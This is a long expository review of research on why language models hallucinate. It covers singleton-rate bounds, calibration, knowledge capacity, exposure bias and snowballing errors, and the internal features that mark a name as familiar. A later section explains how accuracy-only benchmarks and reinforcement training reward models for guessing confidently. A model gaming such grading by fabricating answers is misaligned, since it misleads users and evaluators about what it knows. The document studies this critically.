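The proof does not depend on the model writing one token at a time. As Kalai and Vempala point out, the log-probabilities of a document's tokens, each given the tokens before it, add up to the log-probability of the whole document. Predicting each next token well is therefore the same goal as matching the distribution of whole documents. The same bound would apply to a system that produced a complete page in a single step, if it were trained to match the same text. Kalai and colleagues call the "autocomplete" view statistically no more significant than the fact that people also speak one word at a time.

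This seems to contradict their *Nature* article, which states that next-word pretraining "creates statistical pressure towards hallucination". The two are compatible if the pressure comes from fitting the distribution of text, as next-token training does, and not from the order in which the words are produced.

The proof doesn't account for the limits of real networks, though. Kalai and Vempala accept that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, may start a sentence that it can't finish truthfully, and an early error may lead to others later in the answer. A model's design can also add errors. Trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from only the two before it. After "she lost it and was completely out of", the model's only input is "out of", so it picks "her mind" over "his mind" no more often than chance would.

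### Predictable facts, rewording and errors in the data

Many rare facts are partly predictable, whereas the theorem treats each answer as an independent random draw. For example, someone's university and field narrow down the likely title of their dissertation. Kalai and Vempala have a version of the theorem for such cases, which allows some unseen statements to be more likely than average by up to a fixed factor. The bound weakens as that factor grows. They see no statistical reason for a model to get facts wrong if those facts follow a rule completely, such as 572 < 120523.

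Kalai and Vempala make a similar point about books and articles. The titles tend to appear on authors' CVs, on institutions' websites and in several indexes, so they have probably occurred more than once in a web-sized corpus, and the missing mass should be small. By this reasoning, the dissertation question that Kalai and colleagues use as an example fits their theorem poorly, because the title was probably in several places in the training data and the models still got it wrong. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause of such errors.

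The same fact can be worded in many ways, which complicates both the theorem and the counting. Kalai and colleagues assume that each fact can be written only one way, and they expect more hallucinations if there are several. Kalai and Vempala instead define calibration over pieces of information, since the probability of any exact wording means little. Anyone who estimates the singleton rate from a real corpus also has to count facts rather than strings. Otherwise, "Born on 4 January" and "her birthday is January 4" would count as two separate facts, each seen once.

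Counting copies makes a rare fact look well covered. The Good–Turing estimate assumes independent draws, but fifty websites may carry the same press release, and counting all fifty treats one original observation as fifty. Developers usually remove duplicates, which turns such a fact back into a singleton.

The theorem also assumes that everything in the training data is true. Kalai and colleagues expect copied falsehoods to raise real error rates. This probably affects niche facts more than common ones. If the only document that gives a woman's birthday has a misprint, a model that learns its text perfectly will repeat the wrong date, because the correct one appears nowhere else in the data.

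### After post-training

The bound subtracts δ, so a badly calibrated model can escape it. Kalai and colleagues give the trivial example of a program with a question-and-answer database and a calculator. It answers what it can look up or compute and otherwise writes "I don't know", so it never hallucinates, but it matches the distribution of ordinary text very poorly. They conclude that only base models have to hallucinate, and that a well-aligned model should be poorly calibrated in their sense.

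Post-training does move models in that direction. On a multiple-choice exam, the base version of GPT-4 gave probabilities that closely matched how often its answers were right, and the match was worse after reinforcement learning. This is the familiar kind of calibration, so the result is only indirect evidence about δ. But post-trained models still fabricate. When asked what PGGB stands for, ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and DeepSeek suggested "Perfect Guard Group Buy". One correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain. The theorem doesn't imply that post-trained models must make such errors, and Kalai and colleagues blame their persistence on tests that reward guessing.

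Poor calibration does not prevent errors if the model keeps guessing. A model that gave 1 January as the birthday of everyone it hadn't read about would be very badly calibrated. The bound would imply no minimum error rate for this model, yet it would be wrong about almost all of those people.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, generalize this point. They use Kalai and Vempala's assumptions that true statements are rare and that all statements missing from the training data are equally likely to be true. Let K be the largest possible number of true statements and |U| the number of statements missing from the data. Then, on average, at most K/|U| of what a model writes beyond its training data is true, whether or not the model is calibrated. Most of the model's probability falls on false statements if it is spread widely, and concentrating it on one statement doesn't help because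 the model has no basis for picking a true one. In this framework, a model can avoid hallucination entirely only by never writing a statement that is absent from its training data.

That conclusion depends on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely. A model that can work out a new fact from known ones, or look it up, has a basis for choosing among them. The framework leaves out both ways of establishing truth and counts a statement as a fact only if the source of the training text could have produced it. Das and Srivastava also ran an experiment with simple word-sequence models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of new sentences in a model's output closely tracked the share that judges rejected. However, the judges only had to decide whether a sentence could be a review, so the experiment tested whether the text made sense and provides little evidence about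 fabricated facts.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that hallucination is inevitable for every model. In one proof, they take any list of models that a computer could enumerate and construct a set of correct answers that differs from each model's answers on at least one question. In another, a model must answer yes or no to whether a given program will ever stop. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve for every program. Abstaining earns no credit in either proof, so although the proofs show that no model can answer everything correctly, which Kalai and colleagues also accept, they don't show that a model must state falsehoods.

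### Experiments with controlled singleton rates

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on data whose singleton rate they could set. They began with bigram models, which choose each item using only the one before it. Each fact was an IMDb movie record listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. Miao and Kearns drew 10,000 records with replacement, making some facts much more common than others. They then trained a model on these records and had it generate 10,000 new ones. As the singleton rate went from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

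The direction agrees with the theorem, but the slope is only half what a perfectly calibrated model would show. The models were less well calibrated at higher singleton rates, so the bound still allows these results. The singleton rate alone would therefore have predicted poorly how much these models hallucinated. Miao and Kearns report that the exact relationship varied a lot with the type of model and data, and they treat the theorem as a qualitative guide.

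The researchers then deliberately made calibration worse. In one test they gave extra weight to 312 of 5,000 training records, and in some cases this halved the hallucination rate while the singleton rate stayed the same. The effect was strongest when singletons were common. It disappeared when they gave every record the extra weight, because that restored the original relative frequencies.

They repeated the tests on small transformers by fine-tuning two T5 and two GPT-2 models on 10,000 invented biographies. Datasets with fewer singletons again led to fewer hallucinations. In the smallest model, T5-small, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times in the last third of training reduced hallucinations by roughly 40%, at a singleton rate of about 28%. The same late repetition increased hallucinations in both GPT-2 models. Repetition at the start of training reduced hallucinations by 8–10% in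 GPT-2 but made no lasting difference in T5. Repeating biographies at both the start and the end had little or no effect on any of the models.

The 40% reduction is less useful for niche questions than it looks. Miao and Kearns measured hallucination in text that the models wrote unprompted, and they attribute the improvement to models concentrating on facts learned with high confidence. A model can thus hallucinate less by writing about better-known people, but it can't do this when someone asks about one particular person. When Miao and Kearns prompted T5-small for specific attributes, its accuracy stayed about the same as before the repetition, while an untreated model's accuracy kept slowly improving.

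The experiments support the link between singletons and fabrication under conditions close to those the theory assumes, with structured facts and error-free data. They don't show the size of the effect when a developer pretrains a modern model on web text. They are also not entirely independent of the theory, since the two reviewers listed in the published paper have Kalai's and Vempala's initials and affiliations.

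### Facts that were in the data

Models also make mistakes about facts that appeared in their training text, so missing facts can't be the whole explanation. One possible reason is limited capacity. A model with a finite number of weights can represent only a finite number of sets of answers, so, as Mohsin and colleagues point out, it can't store unlimited facts that have no pattern.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much factual knowledge a model can store. They generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and trained GPT-2-style models only on these biographies. Each person's attributes, excluding the name, carried about 47.6 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Because they had drawn the facts at random,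 they could use a model's loss on the names and attributes to calculate how many bits it must have stored.

"Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3, Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws" counts an exposure each time a model meets a fact in training, in any wording. After 1,000 exposures per fact, the best models stored at least 2 bits of knowledge per weight, and none stored more than 2.3. After 100 exposures, the peak was about 1 bit per weight. The result held for models with 1 million to 500 million weights, and at 1,000 exposures network design made little difference.

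At 2 bits per weight, current models have plenty of space. Storing the birthdays of 100 million people, as day and month, would take about 850 million bits, or some 430 million weights, not counting the names. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain under 14 billion bits of knowledge. If their ratio applies to Llama 3.1 405B, that model could hold about 810 billion bits. The number of exposures is the harder condition to meet, since a niche fact may occur in only a handful of documents, far fewer than the 100 exposures in even the low setting of these experiments.

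Training on other rare facts makes the problem worse. In a further test, Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much models learned about people described in only an eighth of the training text. The rest, which they called junk, described people drawn from a pool of 100 million, so large that each appeared less than once on average. Each useful fact still appeared 100 times, but the models stored only about a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Even with 300 exposures, they stored a third as much as they had with 100 exposures and no junk. Junk that instead repeated the facts of just 1,000 people did no harm.

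The harmful junk consisted of well-formed biographies whose only fault was that each person appeared so rarely, though Allen-Zhu and Li present the result as a lesson about poor data. Web text contains a great many facts that appear this rarely, and the experiment suggests that they interfere with learning the slightly more common ones. When every useful biography began with a special token, much as a website's name might precede its text, the loss shrank from 20-fold to 2-fold. Nothing in the setup told the models what the token meant, so they must have picked up from training alone that the text after it was worth learning.

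Varied wording also matters. Allen-Zhu and Li report from their earlier work that models trained on one fixed wording of each biography could recite it but could answer almost no questions about the facts in it. A fact found in two or three documents appears in at most a few wordings, so a model might correctly complete the sentence from a library record and still invent a title when asked for it directly. That could have happened with Kalai's dissertation, although nobody has tested it.

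A model can also answer a question wrongly when the relevant fact is in its weights and it can state that fact if asked directly. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one out. Across 2,925 questions and eight combinations of model and reasoning setting, models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families chose the wrong scientist between 2.5% and 37.2% of the time. In many of these cases, the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. Hu and colleagues attribute such errors to the strength of common associations. For example, a model asked whether Albert Einstein or Enrico Fermi is the physicist who did not formulate special relativity may still pick Einstein, because so much of its training text mentions him and relativity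 together.

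## Exposure bias: how one false statement leads to more

Missing knowledge can explain why a model gets a single birthday wrong. But a biography contains dozens of statements, and each one becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the next. A false birthplace can therefore lead the model to name the wrong university and employer.

### Training on real text, writing from generated text

Suppose the training data contains one sentence about an obscure geologist: "Ingrid Moe was born in Bergen, studied at the University of Bergen and worked for a mining company." During training, the model predicts each word from the real words before it. After "born in", it might give Oslo a probability of 0.5 and Bergen only 0.1, which adds −ln 0.1, or about 2.3, to the loss. The model still predicts the university from a context that contains "Bergen", even though it gave Oslo a higher probability.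 Using the real text as context in place of the model's own guesses is called teacher forcing.

When the trained model writes its own biography of Moe, its wrong guess, "Oslo", stays in the context. This makes "University of Oslo" a likely continuation, perhaps followed by a job at a museum in the city, so one wrong word can lead to three false statements. In training, the model never had to continue a biography that gave Moe the wrong birthplace. This mismatch between training on reference text and generating from the model's own earlier output is called exposure bias.

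One mistake can lead to others in two ways. A context that contains a mistake may be so unlike the training text that the model predicts badly from it, and most research on exposure bias has tried to measure this effect. The model may also predict well from a false premise and still produce another false statement. Many people born in Oslo study there, so even a model that matched human text exactly would tend to write "University of Oslo" after wrongly stating that someone was born in Oslo. Getting the model used to its own mistakes would not remove this tendency to stay consistent with them.

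### The early dispute, 2015–2022

In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues warned that errors could build up quickly along a generated sequence. Their method starts by giving the model the real previous word during training, then gradually replaces it with the model's own prediction. They used it in their winning entry to a 2015 image-captioning contest. Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues called the problem exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015). They noted that a model trained in the usual way sees only words that branch off the real text, and proposed training it on whole sequences it had written itself.

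An early link between exposure bias and hallucination came from research on machine translation. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained German–English systems on medical texts, then tested them on medical texts, IT texts, legal texts, the Koran and subtitles. Their annotators counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. The rate was 1–2% on medical texts and 33–35% on the others. One system translated "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him") as "Do not pass it". It translated a verse about people who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines", which is the kind of warning found in medicine leaflets.

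To find out why, Wang and Sennrich compared the probabilities that a system gave to correct translations and to random medical sentences of the same length. On unfamiliar material, the correct translations were clearly ahead only for the first few words. A system that started the wrong sentence was therefore unlikely to find its later words much less probable than those of the correct translation. They then trained the systems further by having them write several complete translations and favouring those closest to the reference, which avoids exposure bias. Hallucinations on unfamiliar material fell from 35% to 29% in one version and from 33% to 26% in another. Most of them remained, so exposure bias was only part of the cause. Even the reduction might have another explanation, since the extra training also changed what the systems were rewarded for.

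Others doubted that exposure bias was a distinct problem. Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, argued that teacher forcing follows from the rules of probability when the goal is to match whole texts one word at a time. A large enough model trained this way can match its training text, so Schmidt thought the real difficulty was generalising to new text.

*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tried to measure the effect by comparing how a model trained on Wikipedia continued real article openings and openings it had written itself. If errors accumulated, the model should have done clearly worse after its own openings, especially long ones. But on automatic measures the difference was only about 1–2%. Human raters saw a gap of about 1% in quality and 3% in how well the continuation fitted the opening, and neither gap clearly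 grew as the openings lengthened from 20 to 60 words. Even when the researchers shuffled the words of a real opening, the model gradually returned to normal text, a tendency the paper calls self-recovery.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, reached the opposite conclusion. They borrowed a result from imitation learning, the study of machines that learn by copying an expert. Let ε be a model's average error per token when it continues real text, T the number of tokens, and R its total error when it continues its own text. Then

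$$T\varepsilon \le R \le T^2\varepsilon$$

The lower limit on total error applies if errors don't accumulate, and the upper limit is the worst case. Error means how far the model's probabilities depart from those of a reference model. Arora and colleagues had GPT-2 complete 20,000 Wikipedia passages, up to 512 tokens, and found that the total error grew faster than the length. Greedy decoding produced 61% more error than it would have without accumulation, and ordinary random sampling produced 39% more.

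They describe this growth as nearly quadratic, but it was far below the worst case. For a text of 512 tokens, the upper limit is 512 times the lower limit, while the measured total under greedy decoding was only about 1.6 times the lower limit. Much of the visible degradation was repetition. In one completion, GPT-2 repeatedly wrote that the British and the Americans had broken a blockade on 23 December.

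None of these experiments with Wikipedia text checked facts, so a fluent biography that wrongly placed Ingrid Moe in Oslo could have scored well in all of them. The experiments show how well small, early models handled unfamiliar contexts, but not how much one false statement leads to others.

### Snowballing

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested language models with 1,500 yes-or-no questions on three subjects: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 began their answers with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. When that first word was wrong, a false justification usually followed. For example, GPT-4 said that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but that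 product is 9,685.

The researchers then asked about each false justification in a new session, for instance whether 13 divides 9,677. On average across the three subjects, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Zhang and colleagues called such claims snowballed hallucinations, because the model makes them to support an earlier error although it can recognise them as false when asked about them separately. The claims were always false, so a general tendency to answer no would have inflated the figures. ChatGPT didn't reject everything, though, since it caught only 37% of its errors on prime numbers.

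These questions take several steps to work out, and the models gave an answer before doing any of them. When the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, GPT-4's average error rate fell from 83% to 4%, and both models answered every senator question correctly. Raising the temperature made almost no difference. Step-by-step reasoning didn't end the snowballing altogether, since about 95% of the few mistakes GPT-4 still made involved claims that it rejected when asked separately.

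Reasoning before answering helps if the model can work out or recall the answer. If its training data didn't include where Ingrid Moe was born, the model can't work that out by reasoning for longer.

### Why (1 − e)^n misleads

In 2023, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that long generated texts are bound to go wrong. If each token has a probability e of being an error, and errors are independent, a text of n tokens is free of errors with probability (1 − e)^n. At an error rate of 1%, this probability is 37% for 100 tokens and less than one in 20,000 for 1,000 tokens.

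The formula treats all tokens alike. In "Ingrid Moe was born in Bergen", the word "in" is almost certain after "born", while "Bergen" depends on knowing about Moe. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, propose separate error rates for k key tokens and for the rest:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

If a text of 1,000 tokens has 20 key tokens, each with an error rate of 2%, and the other tokens are always right, the whole text is correct 67% of the time. Arbuzov and colleagues describe their model as a synthesis of other people's findings, and nobody has yet measured all its quantities together. It is also not very reassuring for niche subjects, where the language model lacks the names, dates and titles it needs. If the error rate on the 20 key tokens were 30%, only about one text in 1,250 would be entirely correct.

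Errors within an article are not independent. Suppose each article makes ten claims, and one claim in ten is false on average. If errors were independent, 35% of the articles would contain no false claims. If errors always occurred together, so that a tenth of the articles were entirely false and the rest entirely true, 90% would contain none. The average error rate is the same in both cases, so you can't work out from it how many articles are safe to use. The more errors cluster, the more a reader who finds one should suspect the rest of the article.

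### Replacing the first wrong fact

Sadi and colleagues ran two experiments to test where errors start and how they spread. The first includes the comparison described earlier, in which two base models, Pythia and Mamba, each answered only 3 of 200 obscure questions correctly. Pythia uses attention, which lets the model look back directly at every earlier token. Mamba replaces attention with a state-space mixer, which carries forward a running summary of the text. Recall of obscure facts was the same with either design, so attention probably isn't the source of the first error.

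The design did affect how the models used a false statement in their context. Sadi and colleagues placed one, such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney", among true sentences and told the models to answer only from the text. They tested 111 facts, varying the length of the text and the position of the false sentence. The largest Pythia model repeated the falsehood in 650 of 666 cases, and the matching Mamba model in 566. At half that size, the figures were 648 for Pythia and 186 for Mamba. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain Pythia's behaviour, because the gap remained on facts that both models in a pair had answered correctly without the text. The larger Mamba models did read the inserted sentence. When it was true and Mamba didn't already know it, the largest model repeated it in 7 of 8 cases.

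A model told to answer only from the text should say "Sydney", so Pythia was arguably following its instructions better. The experiment still shows how strongly attention models rely on the text in their context. If they rely on their own earlier sentences in the same way, a false birthplace they generate would strongly influence what they write next. This is an inference, because the false sentences in the experiment came from the researchers.

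The second experiment used false statements that models had made themselves. Three post-trained models, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.6-27B and ALLaM-2-7B, answered 200 obscure questions from SimpleQA. Sadi and colleagues selected 111 answers in which a model had stated a wrong fact and then built on it. For example, GPT-OSS named the wrong engineer when asked who developed Japan's first arc lamp, then added an employer and a city where the lamp was demonstrated. The researchers replaced the name with either the right one, Ichisuke Fujioka, or a different wrong one, Shoichi Tanaka, and had the model continue from there. They also asked each question again on its own.

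Inserting the correct fact reduced the share of answers containing a later error from 92.5% to 48.1%. All three models improved, though GPT-OSS contributed too few answers for a firm result. But inserting a different wrong fact worked just as well. Excluding refusals, 54.6% of answers had no later error after the correct fact and 60.8% had none after the new wrong one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When asked the questions separately, the models answered correctly in only 2 of 111 cases.

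The fall from 92.5% to 48.1% probably overstates how much the first error caused. The researchers chose these answers because they contained errors, and bad answers tend to look better when a model rewrites them, whatever the change. Sadi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the later errors may have been separate fabrications that happened to be less common after a new opening. Comparing the right name with the new wrong name avoids this problem, and that comparison shows no benefit from using the right name.

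Zhang and colleagues asked about things their models could work out or recall, so the models could often recognise the later falsehoods. On obscure questions, the first error almost never suppressed a fact that the model could otherwise have recalled. GPT-OSS could not recall the engineer's name, and it probably could not have recalled his employer either.

### Do larger models snowball more?

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured in July how false claims spread through whole responses. The tests covered three families of open models with up to 32 billion weights. In most tests, a Claude model with web search split each response into claims and marked each as supported or unsupported. Some unsupported claims may therefore be unverifiable rather than false, but for simplicity they are all counted as false in the figures below.

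Within the Qwen3 family, a claim was more likely to be false if the previous one was false. The likelihood increased by a factor of 1.08 for the model with 0.6 billion weights, and this factor rose steadily with model size to 1.71 for the one with 8 billion. These figures cover only responses that contained both true and false claims, which excludes subjects that a model knew completely or not at all. Without that restriction, the factors ran from 1.28 to 2.85.

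In percentage points, the gap between the error rates after false and true claims barely grew beyond 1.7 billion weights. For the smallest model, 74% of claims were false after a true one and 80% after a false one. For the 8-billion model, both figures were lower, at 29% and 50%. The gap was 20 points at 1.7 billion weights and 21 points at both 4 and 8 billion, so the ratio between the two rates grew over that range almost entirely because errors after true claims became rarer. Neighbouring claims also often concern the same thing, such as someone's early career, so a model that knows nothing about that period may get several claims wrong without any of them causing the others.

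Chakrabarti concludes that "bigger language models are less reliable", mainly from how much the share of false claims rises between the start and the end of a response. On FActScore, a test that asks for biographies, the relative rise was 1.6% for the smallest Qwen3 model and 229.6% for the largest. Applying each rise to the starting rate gives the rate at the end:

| Qwen3 model | False at the start | Relative rise | False at the end |
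|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 97.0% | 1.6% | 98.6% |
| 1.7B | 90.1% | 5.8% | 95.3% |
| 4B | 66.5% | 38.7% | 92.2% |
| 8B | 42.4% | 63.2% | 69.2% |
| 14B | 15.8% | 127.2% | 35.9% |
| 32B | 13.8% | 229.6% | 45.5% |

The largest model's error rate more than tripled, but it was still less than half the smallest model's. The smallest model barely got worse because almost everything it wrote was false from the beginning. For a reader who wants a correct biography, the 32-billion model is a better choice than the smallest one, even for the last paragraph. It ended with a higher error rate than the 14-billion model, although both estimates are uncertain.

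The larger model's advantage shrank on subjects from real chatbot conversations, and half of these subjects had no Wikipedia page. The 32-billion-parameter model's share of false claims rose from 45% to about 85% by the end of its answers, compared with roughly 92% at the end for the smallest model. The test probably exaggerates both figures because it counted any claim missing from a small set of web pages as false. Still, it suggests that even a fairly large model can end a long answer about an obscure subject with few claims that anyone can confirm.

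Responses may also get worse as they go on because the facts in them get rarer. A biography usually starts with the best-known facts, such as a person's occupation, and gets to minor awards and early jobs later. A model would then make more errors towards the end even without exposure bias. Chakrabarti's statistical model allows for some responses being harder than others, but not for facts getting rarer within a response.

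Chakrabarti also tried to interrupt the spread by running a stronger model alongside the one being tested. Where the two disagreed sharply, the procedure made tokens with an unusual amount of disagreement less likely, while keeping the average disagreement the same. This cut false claims in the rest of the response by 35–74% across six models. It is the strongest sign in the study that later errors are avoidable, but the procedure relies on the stronger model's probabilities, so some of the improvement may come from that model's knowledge. Chakrabarti also chose the best setting for each model and presents the results as an upper limit for this kind of control. The tested model's own uncertainty is less useful because it drops almost immediately after a false claim begins, which weakens detectors that depend on it.

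### Long articles on obscure subjects

Chakrabarti's figures allow a rough estimate of how many false claims result from earlier ones. For the 8-billion-parameter model, 29% of claims were false after a true claim and 50% after a false one. If the chance of a false claim depended only on the previous claim, about 37% of all claims would be false in the long run. If false claims had no effect on the next claim, the rate would be 29%. Stopping the spread completely would therefore remove about a fifth of the false claims, even if each false claim caused the whole increase after it. The rest would remain because the model would still lack the facts.

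Correcting the first mistake in a generated article is therefore not enough. In the arc lamp experiment, nearly half of the answers were still wrong after the researchers supplied the right fact. An editor who changes Ingrid Moe's birthplace to Bergen must also check her university and employer, and should look especially closely at the later paragraphs. Asking the model about each claim separately can expose a contradiction if the model has the relevant knowledge, as it did with GPT-4 and prime factors. But the SimpleQA results suggest that this will rarely produce the right answer about an obscure person.

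Writing each section in a fresh context should stop a false statement in one section from shaping the next. The sections may then contradict each other, which would at least alert an editor to a problem. In an article written in one pass, the Oslo birthplace, the University of Oslo and the Oslo museum all fit together, so an editor checking for consistency would find nothing wrong.

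## Why models answer instead of saying they do not know

A model that has never read where Ingrid Moe was born could say so, which would prevent the later errors about her university and employer. But it will do so only if some internal signal registers that the fact is missing and changes what the model writes. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai even though it was instructed to answer only if it knew. Those answers don't show whether the model lacked such a signal or had one that didn't affect its output, so researchers have looked for these signals inside other models.

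### Features that mark a name as familiar

As a model reads, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks these lists down into a few active features, many of which respond to one recognisable thing. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to study two Gemma 2 models and a Llama 3.1 model. They tested the models on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong.

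One feature responded mainly to known names and another mainly to unknown ones, across all four kinds of subject. In the smaller Gemma model, the first feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men" and the second on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

These features also affect what the model does. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown subjects. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the model refused almost every time, and when they removed that feature from the weights, refusals fell sharply. Strengthening the "known" feature made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. Because the autoencoders were trained on the base model, they suggest that post-training taught the assistant to use a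 distinction the base model already made.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that Claude declines to answer by default. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a group of "can't answer" features is active whenever the model is responding to a user, and features for familiar names and known answers suppress them. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, nothing suppressed the default, and Claude said it had no definite record of him. When they artificially activated the "known answer" features, it named a seemingly random sport. Without the conversation format, Claude completed the sentence about Batkin with "pickleball", as a base model might.

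A familiar name can switch off a model's refusal to answer even when the model lacks the fact. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which other people wrote. Some of the "known" features were active, though less strongly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them, Claude declined to answer. Without any intervention, Claude declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

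Something similar may have happened with Kalai's dissertation. His name appears on many papers, so a model could recognise it and drop its default refusal even if it could not recall the title. Nobody has examined the internals of the three models that answered to check this. Ferrando and colleagues also discarded subjects that fell between known and unknown, where such errors seem most likely. The account of Claude is incomplete too, because activating its "unknown name" features was not enough to make it refuse the question about Michael Jordan, and the interventions that did work had to be very strong.

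### When the signal makes no difference

A model can still answer when its internal activity shows that a name is unfamiliar. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion weights on 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. The prompt asked for one sentence saying who each person was. Before the model wrote anything, Brzezinka measured how concentrated its activity was in a few neurons. This measure separated famous athletes from obscure ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00.

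The models almost never acted on the difference. Of 2,520 answers, two were refusals and one was hedged. The request for a single sentence may have discouraged caveats, but "I don't know" is a single sentence. The training examples may matter more. Gemma 2's developers included data to encourage refusals, and a model that has seen few such examples may never learn to decline to answer when a name is unfamiliar.

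A model's familiarity with a name was also a poor guide to whether its answer was right. Brzezinka asked about each famous athlete five times and had another model grade the answers. From smallest to largest, the models got all five answers right for 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 athletes. The smallest model recognised famous names about as well as the largest, but it often invented achievements, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. The strict grading failed some answers only because they were cut off. With a more lenient grader, the counts rose to 6, 16, 24 and 33, but the gap between the models remained large.

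### What right-or-wrong grading rewards

A model that can detect its own uncertainty won't necessarily express it. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing. Most award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point. Some answer always has at least a small chance of being right, so abstaining is never the best choice on these tests.

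Suppose two models each know the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions. One abstains on the other 400, while the other guesses and gets 40 of them right. The second model scores higher on accuracy, 64% to 60%, although it has made 360 false statements and the first has made none. Search doesn't remove this incentive, because guessing can still raise the score whenever the search fails to find an answer.

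Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to score responses from 1 to 10, but under its scoring guide an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

They propose stating a confidence target, t, in the question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A correct answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero, so the average score from answering is

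$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The average score for answering is above zero exactly when the model's confidence p is greater than the target t. For a target of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points and the average score is 4p − 3. A model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, while one that is 90% sure would gain 0.6. The 2025 paper gives the penalty at this target as 2, which must be a slip, since a penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above two-thirds.

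India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT have penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want test designers to add stated penalties to the tests that developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench, which grades software fixes. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model may do better on some tests and a bold one on others. Stating the penalty lets the same model guess when there is no penalty for errors and abstain when the penalty is high.

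In the 2026 *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues call tests that state the penalty for errors "open rubric" evaluations. GPT-5-mini often abstained, which lowered its accuracy under ordinary grading. When the instructions said errors carried no penalty and told models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini.

Test developers have only partly adopted the idea. Artificial Analysis's net score for AA-Omniscience subtracts points for wrong answers and neither adds nor subtracts points for refusals, much like a confidence target of 0.5. But AA-Omniscience is largely a hallucination test. Results on general tests such as Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, are still usually reported as the percentage of correct answers. According to the *Nature* article, hallucination tests rarely appear on leaderboards.

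The grading argument proves that guessing raises the expected score on such tests, but it doesn't measure how much hallucination the tests cause. Kalai and colleagues accept that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. The effect depends on developers choosing models and training methods that raise the scores. Training rewards can encourage guessing more directly, and *HalluHard* cites a warning that reinforcement training can make models less likely to refuse unanswerable questions. Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can also encourage fabrication. Bad incentives are therefore a plausible reason why hallucination persists after post-training, though probably not the only one.

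### Obscure subjects and invented ones

If an unfamiliar name triggers a refusal, models should abstain most often when the subject doesn't exist. *HalluHard* tested this prediction after finding high hallucination rates in its main experiment, which used 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and programming. Outside programming, models had to cite sources, and a claim counted as a hallucination if its source didn't exist or didn't support it. Claude Opus 4.5 had an average hallucination rate of 60% without web search and 30% with it. These figures couldn't show whether models would have abstained on short, direct questions.

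The follow-up had 350 short questions. Some were about real but obscure artworks shown in local galleries or papers with fewer than 50 citations, such as "What are the dimensions of 'Surface 6' by Abir Karmakar?" Others used the same templates with invented artworks and papers, such as "Which gallery represents 'Fragments of the Lost Meridian'?" Models abstained more often on the invented items.

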